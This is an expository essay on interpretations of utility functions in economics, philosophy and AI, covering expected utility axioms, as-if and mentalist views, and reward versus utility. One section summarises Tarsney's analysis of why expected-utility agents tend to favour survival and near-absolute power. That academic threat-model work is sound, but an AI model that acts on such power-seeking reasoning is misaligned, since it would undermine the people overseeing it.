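# Utility functions: a tool for reasoning about agents or a description of how they work

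## Utility functions and the question of what they describe

A utility function is a rule that gives a number to each possible outcome of a choice, with higher numbers for the outcomes the chooser likes better. Economists use utility functions to model how people buy, save and insure themselves. Philosophers use them to define rational choice, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use them to reason about machines that pursue goals. All of them call the chooser an "agent", whether it is a person, a firm, an animal or a program.

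The mathematics of utility functions is settled, but people still disagree about what it means to say that an agent has one. The function may only summarize the agent's choices, or it may describe something inside the agent that causes them. It may also be a prediction about what agents become as they grow more capable.

### From preferences to numbers

An agent prefers A to B when it ranks A above B, and it then normally chooses A when it could have either. If it ranks them equally, it is indifferent. When outcomes are certain, numbers can record this ranking and nothing more. *Zero Utils*, an essay on why utility is a number, gives the example of someone who prefers green tea to black. They can write down 5 for green and 1 for black, or 3.89 and −300, and will drink green tea either way.

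Lotteries give the numbers more to do. A lottery, in this literature, is any option whose outcome depends on chance, described by its possible outcomes and the probability of each. A surgical operation is a lottery in this sense, and so is a job offer from a company that may go bankrupt. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

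p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly which preferences among lotteries fit this formula. The preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It never finds two options simply incomparable.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
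- Continuity: if the agent ranks L above M and M above N, there is some mixture of L and N, say L with probability p and N otherwise, that it likes exactly as much as M.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a gamble that yields L with some probability to the same gamble with M in L's place, whatever the rest of the gamble contains.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if it has a utility function u such that it prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Mathematicians call this kind of result a representation theorem. The axioms are demanding, since completeness alone requires the agent to rank every pair of lotteries it could ever meet. But they don't limit what the agent may want, so someone who prefers a toothache to a holiday can still satisfy them.

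An example shows where the numbers come from. Suppose an agent can spend a week off at the coast, in the city or at home, and likes the coast best and home least. We can choose u(coast) = 1 and u(home) = 0 freely, but the agent's preferences then determine u(city). Suppose the agent must choose between a certain week in the city and a lottery that gives it some chance of the coast and otherwise sends it home. It takes the lottery if the coast is nearly certain and the city if the coast is very unlikely. By continuity, it is indifferent at some chance in between. If that chance is 70%, the lottery's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so u(city) = 0.7.

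Suppose the agent faces a new lottery, with a 20% chance of the coast, 50% of the city and 30% of home. The agent likes the city exactly as much as the 70% lottery, so by independence, swapping one for the other makes the new lottery neither better nor worse. After the swap, the chance of the coast is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, and the agent gets home otherwise. The agent therefore likes the original lottery exactly as much as a 55% chance of the coast, and 0.55 is also the lottery's expected utility. The proof, in outline, is that every lottery over the three weeks reduces in this way to some chance of the coast, and the agent always prefers the bigger chance. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome that the agent would accept in exchange for it.

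The scale itself is arbitrary. Replace u by 10u + 3, so that the coast gets 13, the city 10 and home 3:

| Lottery | Expected value of u | Expected value of 10u + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% coast, 50% city, 30% home | 0.55 | 8.5 |
| 50% coast, 50% home | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| 60% city, 40% home | 0.42 | 7.2 |

The order is the same, and would be for any lottery, because probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand column is always ten times the left-hand column plus 3. Any other positive multiplier and any other constant would also preserve the order, but no other kind of change would. Squaring the numbers, for instance, keeps the three weeks in order but gives the city a utility of 0.49. An agent with those utilities would choose the 70% lottery over the city, when in fact it is indifferent between them.

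So the numbers have no absolute size. Calling the city "70% as good" as the coast is meaningless, since on the second scale the figures are 10 and 13. The theorem also provides no way to compare one agent's 10 with another's. Rescaling does preserve the ratios between gaps. On either scale, the step up from home to the city is 7/3 as large as the step from the city to the coast. Temperature works the same way in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

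### A function without a process

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with an agent's preferences and derived the utility function from them. Their proof does not address how the agent came by those preferences. The agent with the week off might have weighed sea air against museums, or it might be repeating a sister's recommendation. If its rankings satisfy the axioms, it has the same utility function in both cases.

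In an older theory, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, a person facing risky options starts from the utility of each outcome. If the theory is read as psychology, the person multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. The formula is the same as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and for many purposes economists treat the two theories as one. But Bernoulli's utilities exist before the choice and help determine it, while an observer works out von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities from a ranking the agent already has. The two functions can even have different shapes for the same person, with one curving upward where the other curves downward.

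The claim "this agent maximises expected utility" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the agent calculates expected utilities and chooses the option with the highest, or only that its preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Evidence that its preferences satisfy the axioms is not by itself evidence that it does the calculation.

A utility function also falls short of describing an agent because the theorem takes the probabilities as known, while real agents act on their own estimates, which may be badly wrong. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, Levine (2026) describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. An observer who saw only the landing could explain it by an ordinary goal and a false belief, or by accurate beliefs and a preference for delivering to highways.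 Levine therefore treats it as an open question how much of an agent's goals and beliefs can be recovered from its behaviour.

### Utility, reward and happiness

Engineers who train AI systems use another number that closely resembles utility. In reinforcement learning, a program or a human rater gives the system's behaviour a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The reward is part of the training set-up, and the engineers usually choose it before the system has any preferences. A utility function, if there is one, describes the preferences of the agent that training produces.

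An agent's utility function might match the reward function used to train it, if training produced an agent that wanted only high reward, but the definitions don't guarantee this. *Is strong coherence anti-natural*, an essay on how values form in intelligent systems, proposes that such systems carry out whatever computations correlated with good performance in the past. On that hypothesis, reward can shape a system's habits without the system looking ahead to reward, or to any other quantity, when it decides.

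Reward also differs from utility in that adding the same number to every reward can change which behaviour is best, because reward usually arrives step by step. Adding the same number to the utility of every final outcome does not. Suppose a robot in a maze receives −1 for every step until it finds the exit. Its total is highest if it leaves by the shortest route. If the reward for each step goes up by 3, the robot earns 2 for every step it stays inside, so it does best by never leaving.

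Some people prefer to talk about reward rather than utility. In the discussion of Eli Tyre's *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments*, an essay sceptical of utility functions, one commenter argued that reward is the clearer notion for agents that act over time, because it applies to sequences of decisions from the start. Another replied that people usually take reward to be something the agent observes, which makes it a poor fit for many preferences. A third mentioned caring about strangers in Mumbai whom they would never meet or hear of. A utility function can include those strangers' welfare because its outcomes don't have to be things the agent observes.

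Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarians, tied utility to pleasure and the absence of pain. The word still carries that suggestion, but decision theory separates utility from happiness. A parent who gives up sleep for a sick child assigns the higher utility to the sleepless night, however miserable it is. A chess program that ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss can have a utility function without feeling anything.

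### A tool with a condition attached

Tyre posted that essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum focused on rationality and AI, on 22 June 2021. A shorter version appears in *Eli's shortform feed*, Tyre's page of brief posts there. Tyre had long assumed that anything that acts like an agent has a corresponding utility function, even if the agent contains no explicit copy of it. The usual argument is that an agent without one can be led to pay for nothing, but Tyre no longer found that convincing. It now seemed to Tyre that using "my utility function" to mean "my preferences" brought in assumptions that nobody had defended. Tyre offered all this as a half-baked intuition.

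In a short reply, Gordon Seidoh Worley concedes that one can always construct a utility function for an agent and say interesting things about its properties. But Worley argues that "it doesn't tell you the thing you need to know" to understand and predict the agent, because agents do not work that way inside. Worley compares this to functional programming, a style of writing code that people use for its benefits even though it fits awkwardly with how computers are physically built. Worley is similarly content to use utility functions for their large benefits on certain problems, as long as there is a "morphism" to other abstractions that deal better with whatever the utility function hides.

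Worley calls the argument "rather handwavy", and parts of it are incomplete. "Always" is stronger than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports, since the theorem covers only agents that satisfy its axioms. The claim does hold if one is free to decide what counts as an outcome, because with enough freedom some utility function will fit any behaviour.

Worley is right that a utility function can leave out what a forecaster needs, but the omission matters when something disturbs the process behind the choices. In the week-off example, two travellers could both have the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0, though one has thought about what each place offers and the other copies the sister. As long as nothing changes, the three numbers predict both travellers perfectly, including their choices among lotteries that neither has seen before. If the sister then has a bad week at the coast and says so, the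 copier's ranking flips while the other traveller's stays the same. The shared utility function could not have shown which traveller was the copier. For a forecaster who expects no such disturbance, the function may be enough.

In mathematics, a morphism is a mapping from one structure to another that preserves the relations within them. Logarithms, for example, turn multiplication into addition, so adding the logarithms of two numbers and converting the sum back gives their product. Worley wants a similar mapping between a utility function and a description of the agent's mechanism, meaning the parts and steps inside the agent that produce its behaviour. For the copying traveller, a mapping would connect the sister's opinion of the coast to the number 1, and a change in her opinion to a particular change in that number.

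Worley's condition is useful because it requires the mapping from mechanism to utility function to match changes as well. Without that requirement, a mapping would always exist, since one could run the mechanism, record its choices and fit a utility function to them. Both travellers pass this weaker test, so it can't distinguish them. A mapping that also matched changes would distinguish them, but the comment does not specify how exact the match must be or how many kinds of change it must cover. The tool is almost always acceptable if the standard is loose, and perhaps almost never if it is strict.

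Worley's is one of five views about what utility functions describe. The others are that a utility function summarises an agent's choices, that utilities are real states inside the agent, that capable agents come to maximise utility whatever they were like at the start, and that utility functions are the wrong abstraction. The disagreement is over four questions: whether saying that an agent maximises a utility function rules out any behaviour, whether models of human choice translate into utility functions, whether trained AI systems have utility functions, and whether one function can describe an agent made of parts.

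## The view that a utility function summarises choices

Many economists who use utility functions treat them as summaries of what a person chooses, and judge them by whether they predict the next choice correctly. These economists don't believe that anyone calculates expected utilities. A utility function used this way is an as-if model. People choose as if they went through its steps, and its users take no position on whether they really do. A process model is meant to describe the steps that people actually take.

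Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage gave the as-if view its standard wording in a 1948 article on risky choices. They wrote that, under expected utility theory, people making a particular class of decisions behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities, whether or not they consciously do so. The theory can therefore be tested only against people's choices, and it doesn't matter whether people report doing the calculations or psychologists can find any trace of them.

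### The billiard player

Friedman and Savage suggest that we could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player knows the equations for how the balls travel, judges every angle by eye, works out the best shot in an instant and then hits it. Nobody thinks that players do this. Friedman returned to the example in a 1953 essay on method in economics, and added that a player who had to explain the secret might say "just figures it out" and rub a rabbit's foot to make sure. The player's explanation doesn't affect the prediction. We trust the equations because a player who couldn't somehow get roughly the same results would not be an expert.

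Friedman reasoned about firms in the same way. A firm may set its prices by habit or guesswork, but if its behaviour is far from what would maximise its returns, it loses money and eventually closes. Most surviving firms therefore behave as if they were maximising returns.

Both examples include a reason to expect the model to fit. Practice weeds out bad billiard players, and competition weeds out bad firms. In cases like picking a pension once in a lifetime, nothing weeds out bad choosers, so the only reason to expect the model to fit is its past record.

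### Preference as choice

Friedman thought economists did not need to find out what goes on in people's heads. The Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took a stricter position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, circulated in 2005 and published in 2008. They treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms, and hold that a person prefers x to y if and only if the person would choose x over y when given the opportunity. The philosopher of economics Ivan Moscati quotes the central passages in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021).

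Gul and Pesendorfer were criticising neuroeconomics, which brings measurements of the brain into the study of economic choice. According to the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they objected to rejecting a model because the brain works differently, but not to using psychology as a source of ideas for models. If a model is only about choices, a brain scan cannot contradict it. A critic on the website Econlib (2006) accepts this logic and compares it to dismissing a study of cats offered as a refutation of a theorem about prime numbers. But the critic complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics separate from psychology by definition.

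That complaint seems right. Researchers have to find out whether facts about the brain help to predict choices, and a definition can't settle the question. Harrison and Ross add in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* that Gul and Pesendorfer dismiss some variables about how people process a decision and keep others, without a principle for telling them apart.

Moscati also collects objections from within economics to defining preference as choice. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences: someone who leaves home without an umbrella may enjoy the rain or may expect sunshine. Choices can also be mistakes. And game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, relies on preferences between outcomes that nobody can choose alone. Suppose two shops are each deciding whether to cut prices. Each would most like to be the only one to do so, and the analysis depends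 on that preference, but neither shop can choose that outcome by itself. Gul and Pesendorfer's own 2001 model of temptation relies on preferences of this sort. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues more generally that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

These objections do not refute Friedman's version. An economist can include preferences and beliefs in a model as separate parts, treat both as fictions, and test only the choices the model predicts.

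### Compressing choices

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way of writing down choices compactly. With 10 possible outcomes, a list of what an agent would pick from every pair has 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 entries. If the agent's choices are transitive, a ranking of the 10 outcomes contains the same information. With 100 outcomes, the list of pairs has 4,950 entries and the ranking has 100.

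Lotteries make the saving far larger. Even 10 outcomes can be mixed into infinitely many lotteries, so no list of pairs could be complete. If the agent satisfies the four axioms, 10 utilities are enough to work out its choice between any two of these lotteries. An observer has to measure only eight of the utilities, since the best and worst outcomes can be set at 1 and 0, like the coast and home in the week-off example. The observer can then predict every later choice between the lotteries, and those predictions could turn out wrong.

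As Shah points out, the theorem doesn't relate one utility to another, so knowing nine of them doesn't help to work out the tenth. Stronger predictions need further assumptions, such as that the agent always prefers more money to less.

### Predicting what an agent will pay

Insurance is the standard case. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its wealth. It has 100, and there is a 25% chance that a fire will cost it 64. Without insurance, it ends up with 100 (utility 10) or with 36 (utility 6), and its expected utility is

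0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9.

A certain wealth of 81 also has utility 9, so the agent will pay anything up to 100 − 81 = 19 for full cover. Its expected loss is only 0.25 × 64 = 16. The same function yields a figure for any other level of wealth or risk:

| Wealth | Chance of losing 64 | Expected loss | Most the agent will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 25% | 16 | 28 |
| 100 | 25% | 16 | 19 |
| 400 | 25% | 16 | 16.52 |
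| 100 | 10% | 6.4 | 7.84 |
| 100 | 50% | 32 | 36 |

An insurer that charges 18 to cover the 25% risk should expect to sell to the agents with 64 and 100, but not to the one with 400.

These predictions depend on the shape of the curve, which a single choice can't determine. Exponential utility functions, for instance, describe agents whose willingness to pay is the same at every level of wealth. One of these agents would also pay at most 19 in the original case, but its limit would still be 19 if its wealth were 64 or 400. To distinguish it from the square-root agent, an observer has to watch it choose when it is richer or poorer.

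Friedman and Savage's article shows how freely the as-if view lets economists adjust the utility curve. Earlier economists believed that each extra unit of money brings less satisfaction than the one before. On that assumption, someone who maximises expected utility never takes a fair bet. Because people do gamble, the leading late nineteenth-century economist Alfred Marshall gave up utility maximisation as an explanation of risky choices. Friedman and Savage kept it and changed the curve. A curve that flattens at low wealth and steepens at higher wealth fits a person who buys both insurance and lottery tickets. They didn't have to show that extra money brings more satisfaction as people get richer, because on their view the curve only records how people choose.

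### Agents whose goals nobody knows

Utility functions also let researchers prove results about whole classes of agents. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes this approach to the AI safety claim that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI agents will tend to seek it unless their developers remove the tendency.

Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, a finite diagram in which some forks are the agent's choices and others are chance events. Every path ends in one of a fixed set of at least three outcomes. At any point in the tree, each strategy available to the agent amounts to a lottery over the outcomes. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

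Tarsney models an agent that maximises expected utility but whose utility function is chosen at random. The random choice must meet three conditions: no outcome gets special treatment, no range of utility functions is impossible, and the probability of an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes is zero. These conditions are meant to express complete ignorance about what the agent wants.

Suppose the agent can move to either of two positions, and one offers every lottery that the other offers and more. The agent can't do worse in the position with more lotteries, and for some utility functions it does better, so it is more likely to go there. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing, and so get whatever would have happened without it, or do something else.

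A stronger result holds when one position extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction. The wider position then contains a slightly better lottery than the agent's favourite in the narrower one, with a little probability moved from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. A random agent therefore chooses the wider position with probability 1. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

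Real options are rarely so easy to compare, because most give up some possibilities to gain others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6.

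An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the other three a utility of 1 has an expected utility of 1 in A and at most 5/6 in B, so it chooses A. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other three 0 can get only 1/3 in A but 1/2 in B, so it chooses B. A forecaster who doesn't know whether most agents are easy to please, like the first, or hard to please, like the second, can't tell which position is more attractive.

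The results are most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Most expected utility maximisers would find such power tempting, unless getting it required great sacrifices or they could expect to do very well without it. The results are much less informative about a world of many competing powers. An agent can also have power in this sense without others losing out. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings.

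The proofs cover agents that nobody has built, so a description of one agent's machinery couldn't support conclusions this general. But the proofs apply only to agents that maximise expected utility. Tarsney calls expected utility maximisation a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the usual argument that optimisation will produce such agents. Tarsney also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random, so a forecaster who knows how developers trained a particular system has better evidence.

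### Are the rival models any different?

Behavioural economists, who want economic models to rest on realistic psychology, have often criticised as-if models and presented their own as process models. The best known of these is prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and give probabilities distorted weights. Researchers who study heuristics, or simple rules of thumb, think prospect theory is also only an as-if model. They prefer rules such as the priority heuristic, in which people compare lotteries one feature at a time.

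Moscati has argued that all of these are as-if models, because their steps are too demanding for people to carry out. Psychologists find that ordinary people struggle with much easier calculations than those in prospect theory. The theory would also be a strange description of anyone's thinking, because a person would have to know the true probability, convert it into a distorted one, and act on the distorted one while knowing it was wrong.

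The priority heuristic seems simpler, but its inventors don't apply it when one lottery's expected value is at least twice the other's. So people would have to compare the expected values before knowing whether to use it.

A defender of these models could reply that the brain does the sums unconsciously. Moscati answers that the only support for unconscious sums is that they predict the right choices, which is the same support that an as-if model has. This answer seems inadequate, because scientists can study unconscious processes by measuring more than choices. Difficulty with arithmetic is also weak evidence about what a brain can compute. Few people could calculate the distance to a cup from the small differences between what their two eyes see, yet their brains use those differences whenever they reach for one. Moscati is more convincing in denying that a model's success with choices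 shows that people go through its steps.

Moscati still wants to keep the psychological vocabulary, and calls this position "as-if mentalism". On this view, economists may talk about preferences, beliefs and emotions wherever it helps, without supposing that these words refer to real mental states. Moscati therefore rejects Gul and Pesendorfer's claim that preference is the same thing as choice. Moscati also rejects the argument of the theorists Franz Dietrich and Christian List that if we accept a well-established theory, we must accept that the mental states it mentions exist.

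### Explanation and failure

It is fair to ask whether a model explains anything if its own users don't believe in its steps. One critic, writing in Evonomics, objects that the billiard analogy "tells us nothing about billiard players" and finds Friedman's argument circular. The objection has some force, because if experts are by definition people who make their shots, it is no achievement to predict that they will. But the equations also predict where an expert will aim when the balls are in a position nobody has seen before, and that prediction could fail. The equations don't describe how experts miss, since they are the same for a player with failing eyesight and a player with a sore arm, who will miss different shots.

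Moscati argues that a false story about a mechanism can still be useful. Economists can use it to organise what they know, to reason about what would happen if someone's preferences were different, and to repair a model that has failed. Moscati is willing to call it a "story" rather than an "explanation" for anyone who insists that only true accounts explain.

In the insurance example, the utility function explains why the agent with 64 pays more than the agent with 400 for the same cover. The fire would lower the first agent's utility by 8 units and the second's by about 1.7. One curve can account for many choices in this way, but it doesn't explain why it has that shape or show whether an advertising campaign would change it.

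Friedman preferred a deeper explanation where he had one. He imagined a hypothesis that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each were trying to get the most sunlight. It correctly predicts that leaves are generally denser on the south side, except where something shades it. But Friedman found it more attractive to suppose that leaves grow better where there is sun. His reason was that this hypothesis belongs to a wider theory that has survived more attempts to contradict it, not that its assumption is more realistic. That is still a good reason to look for mechanisms, because a claim about a mechanism usually has consequences beyond the behaviour that first suggested it.

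Users of a model also need to know where it will fail. Friedman's example was the formula for a body falling in a vacuum, s = ½gt². It works well for a ball dropped from a roof, although the air pressure there is about 15 pounds per square inch, but badly for a feather. It also works badly for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, although the thinner air there is closer to a vacuum. Friedman concluded that we have to find a theory's limits by trying it out, not by checking its assumptions, and that the list of circumstances in which it works is part of the theory and grows with experience.

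The same example also counts against his view. Physicists who tried to explain the formula's errors arrived at a fuller theory that includes air resistance. Anyone who knows that resistance increases with speed can predict, without dropping anything, that the formula will be inaccurate at 30,000 feet, which nobody could work out from the formula and its record of success from rooftops alone.

Utility functions have the same weakness. Moscati cites studies in which people were more averse to risk when choosing home insurance than when choosing car insurance. A curve fitted to their car policies would underestimate what they pay to insure their homes, and the insurer couldn't tell this from the curve. Such errors are even more likely when someone deliberately changes the agent or its surroundings.

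Friedman replies that a fuller theory may not be worth the extra work when the simple one is good enough for the purpose, as it plainly is for a ball dropped from a roof. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose argument Moscati discusses, adds that economists know little about the psychological processes behind choices and do well to avoid controversial claims about them. A mistaken account of those processes would lead to false alarms of its own. But Thoma accepts that studying them may be worthwhile when people violate the theory systematically, as they seem to with home and car insurance.

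Don Ross, who wrote the paper with Harrison, defends the choice-based view by applying it to the combined choices of a market. For Ross, economics is mainly about total supply and demand, so it can ignore the peculiarities of individuals. That works when the peculiarities cancel out, with some customers paying more than the curve predicts and others less. The gap between home and car insurance doesn't cancel out, because people tend to depart from the curve in the same direction. Averaging also doesn't help a forecaster who has to predict one particular agent.

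## The view that utilities are states inside the agent

Mentalists think that preferences and utilities are states inside an agent. Knowing about a particular agent's internal states helps to predict what it will do. On the mentalist view, a man who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino was already in a state of wanting coffee, and that state helped cause him to go. A utility function describes these states, so it could be wrong about them even if it fitted every choice he had ever made.

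Philosophers have argued about mentalism mostly by asking what we are justified in believing if a theory of choice succeeds. Neuroscientists have looked for utilities in the brain, and some think they have found them in a region just above the eyes.

### Preferences and electrons

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue for mentalism from ordinary scientific practice. Our best theories of economic decisions could not be true unless something played the role of preferences and beliefs. In any normal science, we provisionally accept that the things our best theories need are real, unless we have separate reasons to doubt those theories. Economics is a normal science, so we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

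Dietrich and List compare preferences to electrons. Physicists see only an electron's effects, such as the trail of droplets it leaves in a cloud chamber, yet hardly anyone concludes that electrons are a convenient fiction. Economists see only choices, but Dietrich and List think economists should likewise treat the preferences behind those choices as real. They accept that a utility function simplifies a person's preferences, as a physicist's model simplifies a planet.

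Gul and Pesendorfer, who equate preference with choice, hold that a theory's content is just the choices it implies. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise accept only choices as evidence and still believe in preferences. Dietrich and List also see no good reason to limit the evidence to choices, since the evidence available to a science grows as people invent better instruments and experiments.

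Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show that the dispute matters in practice. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples by size fits both choices. The guest may be too polite to take the biggest apple, but a guest who believed that the biggest apple in any bowl was usually bruised would choose the same way. Dietrich and List argue that one such explanation can be right and another wrong even though both imply the same choices. The two guests have different thoughts, would give different answers if asked, and may choose differently elsewhere. If left alone with the bowl, for example, the polite guest would take the large apple, while the suspicious one would still avoid it.

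The argument's weakest point is the condition about separate reasons for doubt, because psychologists have found many choices that expected utility theory gets wrong. Dietrich and List can answer that rival theories, including prospect theory, also need something that plays the role of preferences. But this answer defends preferences better than utilities, because some of the rivals are rules of thumb, and a person can follow one without attaching a single number to each option.

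The comparison with electrons also makes the case for utilities look somewhat stronger than it is. Physicists can measure an electron's charge in several independent ways, and they can fire electrons at a screen. If we could infer utilities only from the choices they are supposed to explain, we would have much less reason to believe in utilities than in electrons.

### Different minds behind the same choices

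Even if people do have beliefs and utilities inside them, it is hard to work out which ones from their choices. In 1954 Savage went further than von Neumann and Morgenstern by proving that an agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, can be derived from preferences that satisfy his axioms. But the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that the same preferences could also come from quite different beliefs, if the agent combined them with utilities in a different way.

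Imagine two people, Ana and Ben, who are thinking of visiting a museum. For both of them, the visit has a utility of 10 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry. Ana thinks that rain is 30% likely, so the expected utility of her visit is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8.

Ben's beliefs run from 1, for things he considers impossible, to 10, for things he is sure of. They always equal nine times Ana's probabilities plus 1, so he gives rain 3.7 and dry weather 7.3. He also follows a different rule. For each kind of weather, he multiplies his belief by the utility and then subtracts the utility once:

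(3.7 × 10 − 10) + (7.3 × 4 − 4) = 52.2.

That is nine times Ana's figure. The same ratio holds for every other option, so Ana and Ben always make the same choices. But Ben doesn't maximise expected utility, and his beliefs break the laws of probability, because his figures for rain and dry weather add up to more than his figure for certainty.

Zynda concluded that only the features common to all such descriptions are real. On this view, Ana really does think dry weather more likely than rain, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object that this leaves out too much, because how much more likely people think one thing is than another affects how they behave. Hardly anyone would need to think before betting on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien. They might take longer to decide whether to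 bet on Bush or Dick Cheney being one.

A better reply, from *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, is that Ana and Ben are in the same state of mind. We usually measure planks in metres and add the lengths when we lay them end to end. We could instead record each length as 10 to the power of the number of metres. Planks of 2 and 3 metres would then be recorded as 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply these to get their combined length, 100,000. The planks themselves would be the same. Ben's odd scale and odd rule cancel out in the same way.

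Other rival descriptions do describe different minds. Suppose one ticket pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and another pays £10 if it stays dry. Carla thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and £10 is worth the same to her in both, so she doesn't mind which ticket she gets. Dev thinks rain is only 25% likely, but his roof leaks, so money is worth three times as much to him on a wet day. He doesn't mind which ticket he gets either, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1.

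Carla and Dev will agree about every other bet on the weather too. An economist using Savage's theorem would credit Dev with Carla's beliefs, because the theorem assumes that an outcome has the same utility whatever the weather. The economist will discover the mistake when Dev mends his roof, because he will then want the ticket for dry weather, while Carla still won't mind which ticket she gets. Someone could also have exaggerated hopes and exactly enough caution to offset them, and so choose like a person with neither. In all these cases, working out what the person believes and wants takes more than the original choices.

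### A bank machine and a bank teller

Meacham and Weisberg conclude from cases like these that an agent can satisfy the axioms without calculating expected utilities, just as we can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller without its being one. Suppose Sherlock Holmes took on the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but somehow kept his own preferences. Anyone applying the theorem to those preferences would assign him the same beliefs and utilities as before.

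A mentalist could add the assumption that people's real utilities are the ones in the theorem. Meacham and Weisberg ask whether this is a claim about people or a definition. As a claim about people, it conflicts with the evidence. Many of us would drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could rescue the claim by supposing that people enjoy a bargain, but if we did this for every impulse and habit, utility would become whatever is left of preference after we subtract belief. If the assumption is a definition, it can't be false, but people who violate the axioms then have no utilities. We would also need some reason to think that utilities defined this way have anything to do with what people want.

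They conclude that utility is a half-theoretical notion inherited from everyday talk of desire. Psychologists will have to do serious empirical work before we can say more concretely what utilities are, or be sure that the notion is viable. This leaves mentalism open as a hypothesis about people, but rejects the idea that a theorem could establish it without that work.

Okasha (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that mentalism is the better reading of decision theory when we use it to describe people. But he argues that we need behaviourism, on which utilities merely represent preferences, when we use the theory to say how people ought to choose.

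One of Meacham and Weisberg's examples suggests why the two purposes might require different views of utility. Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. His choices may still satisfy all the axioms, because they may fit the utility function of some puritan. For a behaviourist, that function is Jones's utility function, and he has maximised expected utility. For a mentalist, Jones has acted against his strongest desire, but the axioms alone don't explain what is wrong with that. Deriving "maximise expected utility" from "satisfy the axioms" without further assumptions therefore requires the behaviourist reading. Meacham and Weisberg think this achieves little, since on that reading the second piece of advice adds nothing to the first. They seem to be right, but the difficulty is about advice, and a forecaster who wants to know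 what Jones will do next still has good reason to consider his desire for the whisky.

### Preferences about whole situations

Many philosophers are mentalists because they want decision theory to explain actions as people ordinarily do, by what someone wanted and believed. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) accepts this aim but argues that mentalism doesn't serve it.

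A woman drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate can easily explain that the woman prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to keep calm. A decision theorist can't treat the options as "coffee" and "tea", because the woman's preference between them would then reverse overnight. To find consistent preferences, the theorist has to describe the options in much more detail, perhaps as "coffee, on a day with an important meeting, when I'm not running late and there is enough left for my flatmate". A mentalist then has to suppose that the woman had a preference about that whole situation and that it helped cause her choice.

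Thoma doubts that people usually have preferences over such detailed options. On an ordinary morning, a tired person makes coffee, thinking only of coffee. She would have made tea if there had been a meeting, so her choices are consistent at the detailed level, but she never formed an attitude to "coffee on a morning without a meeting".

Preferences about whole situations also explain very little. If we ask a child why they swapped one picture card for another and they say "because I preferred it", we assume they are making fun of us, because we wanted to know whether the new card was prettier, completed a set or gave an advantage in a game. Thoma argues that an economist who treats preferences as patterns of choice can look for these simpler desires just as well as a mentalist can, without having to claim that the child had any attitude to the whole situation.

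A mentalist might answer that nobody could choose so consistently without weighing everything up. But learning or evolution could also produce consistent choices, and decision theory fits some of the behaviour of rats and pigeons. Thoma also cites a psychological theory in which a person attends to one feature of an option at a time, keeps a running total and decides when it passes a threshold, perhaps without ever considering the option as a whole.

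This is a strong case against the idea that people consciously compare whole situations. It is weaker against unconscious comparison, since what a tired person notices at breakfast is poor evidence of what her brain does unconsciously. If her brain combined everything relevant into one quantity for coffee and another for tea, she had something very like a preference about whole situations, even if she was unaware of it. Experiments on brains can test whether they combine information in this way.

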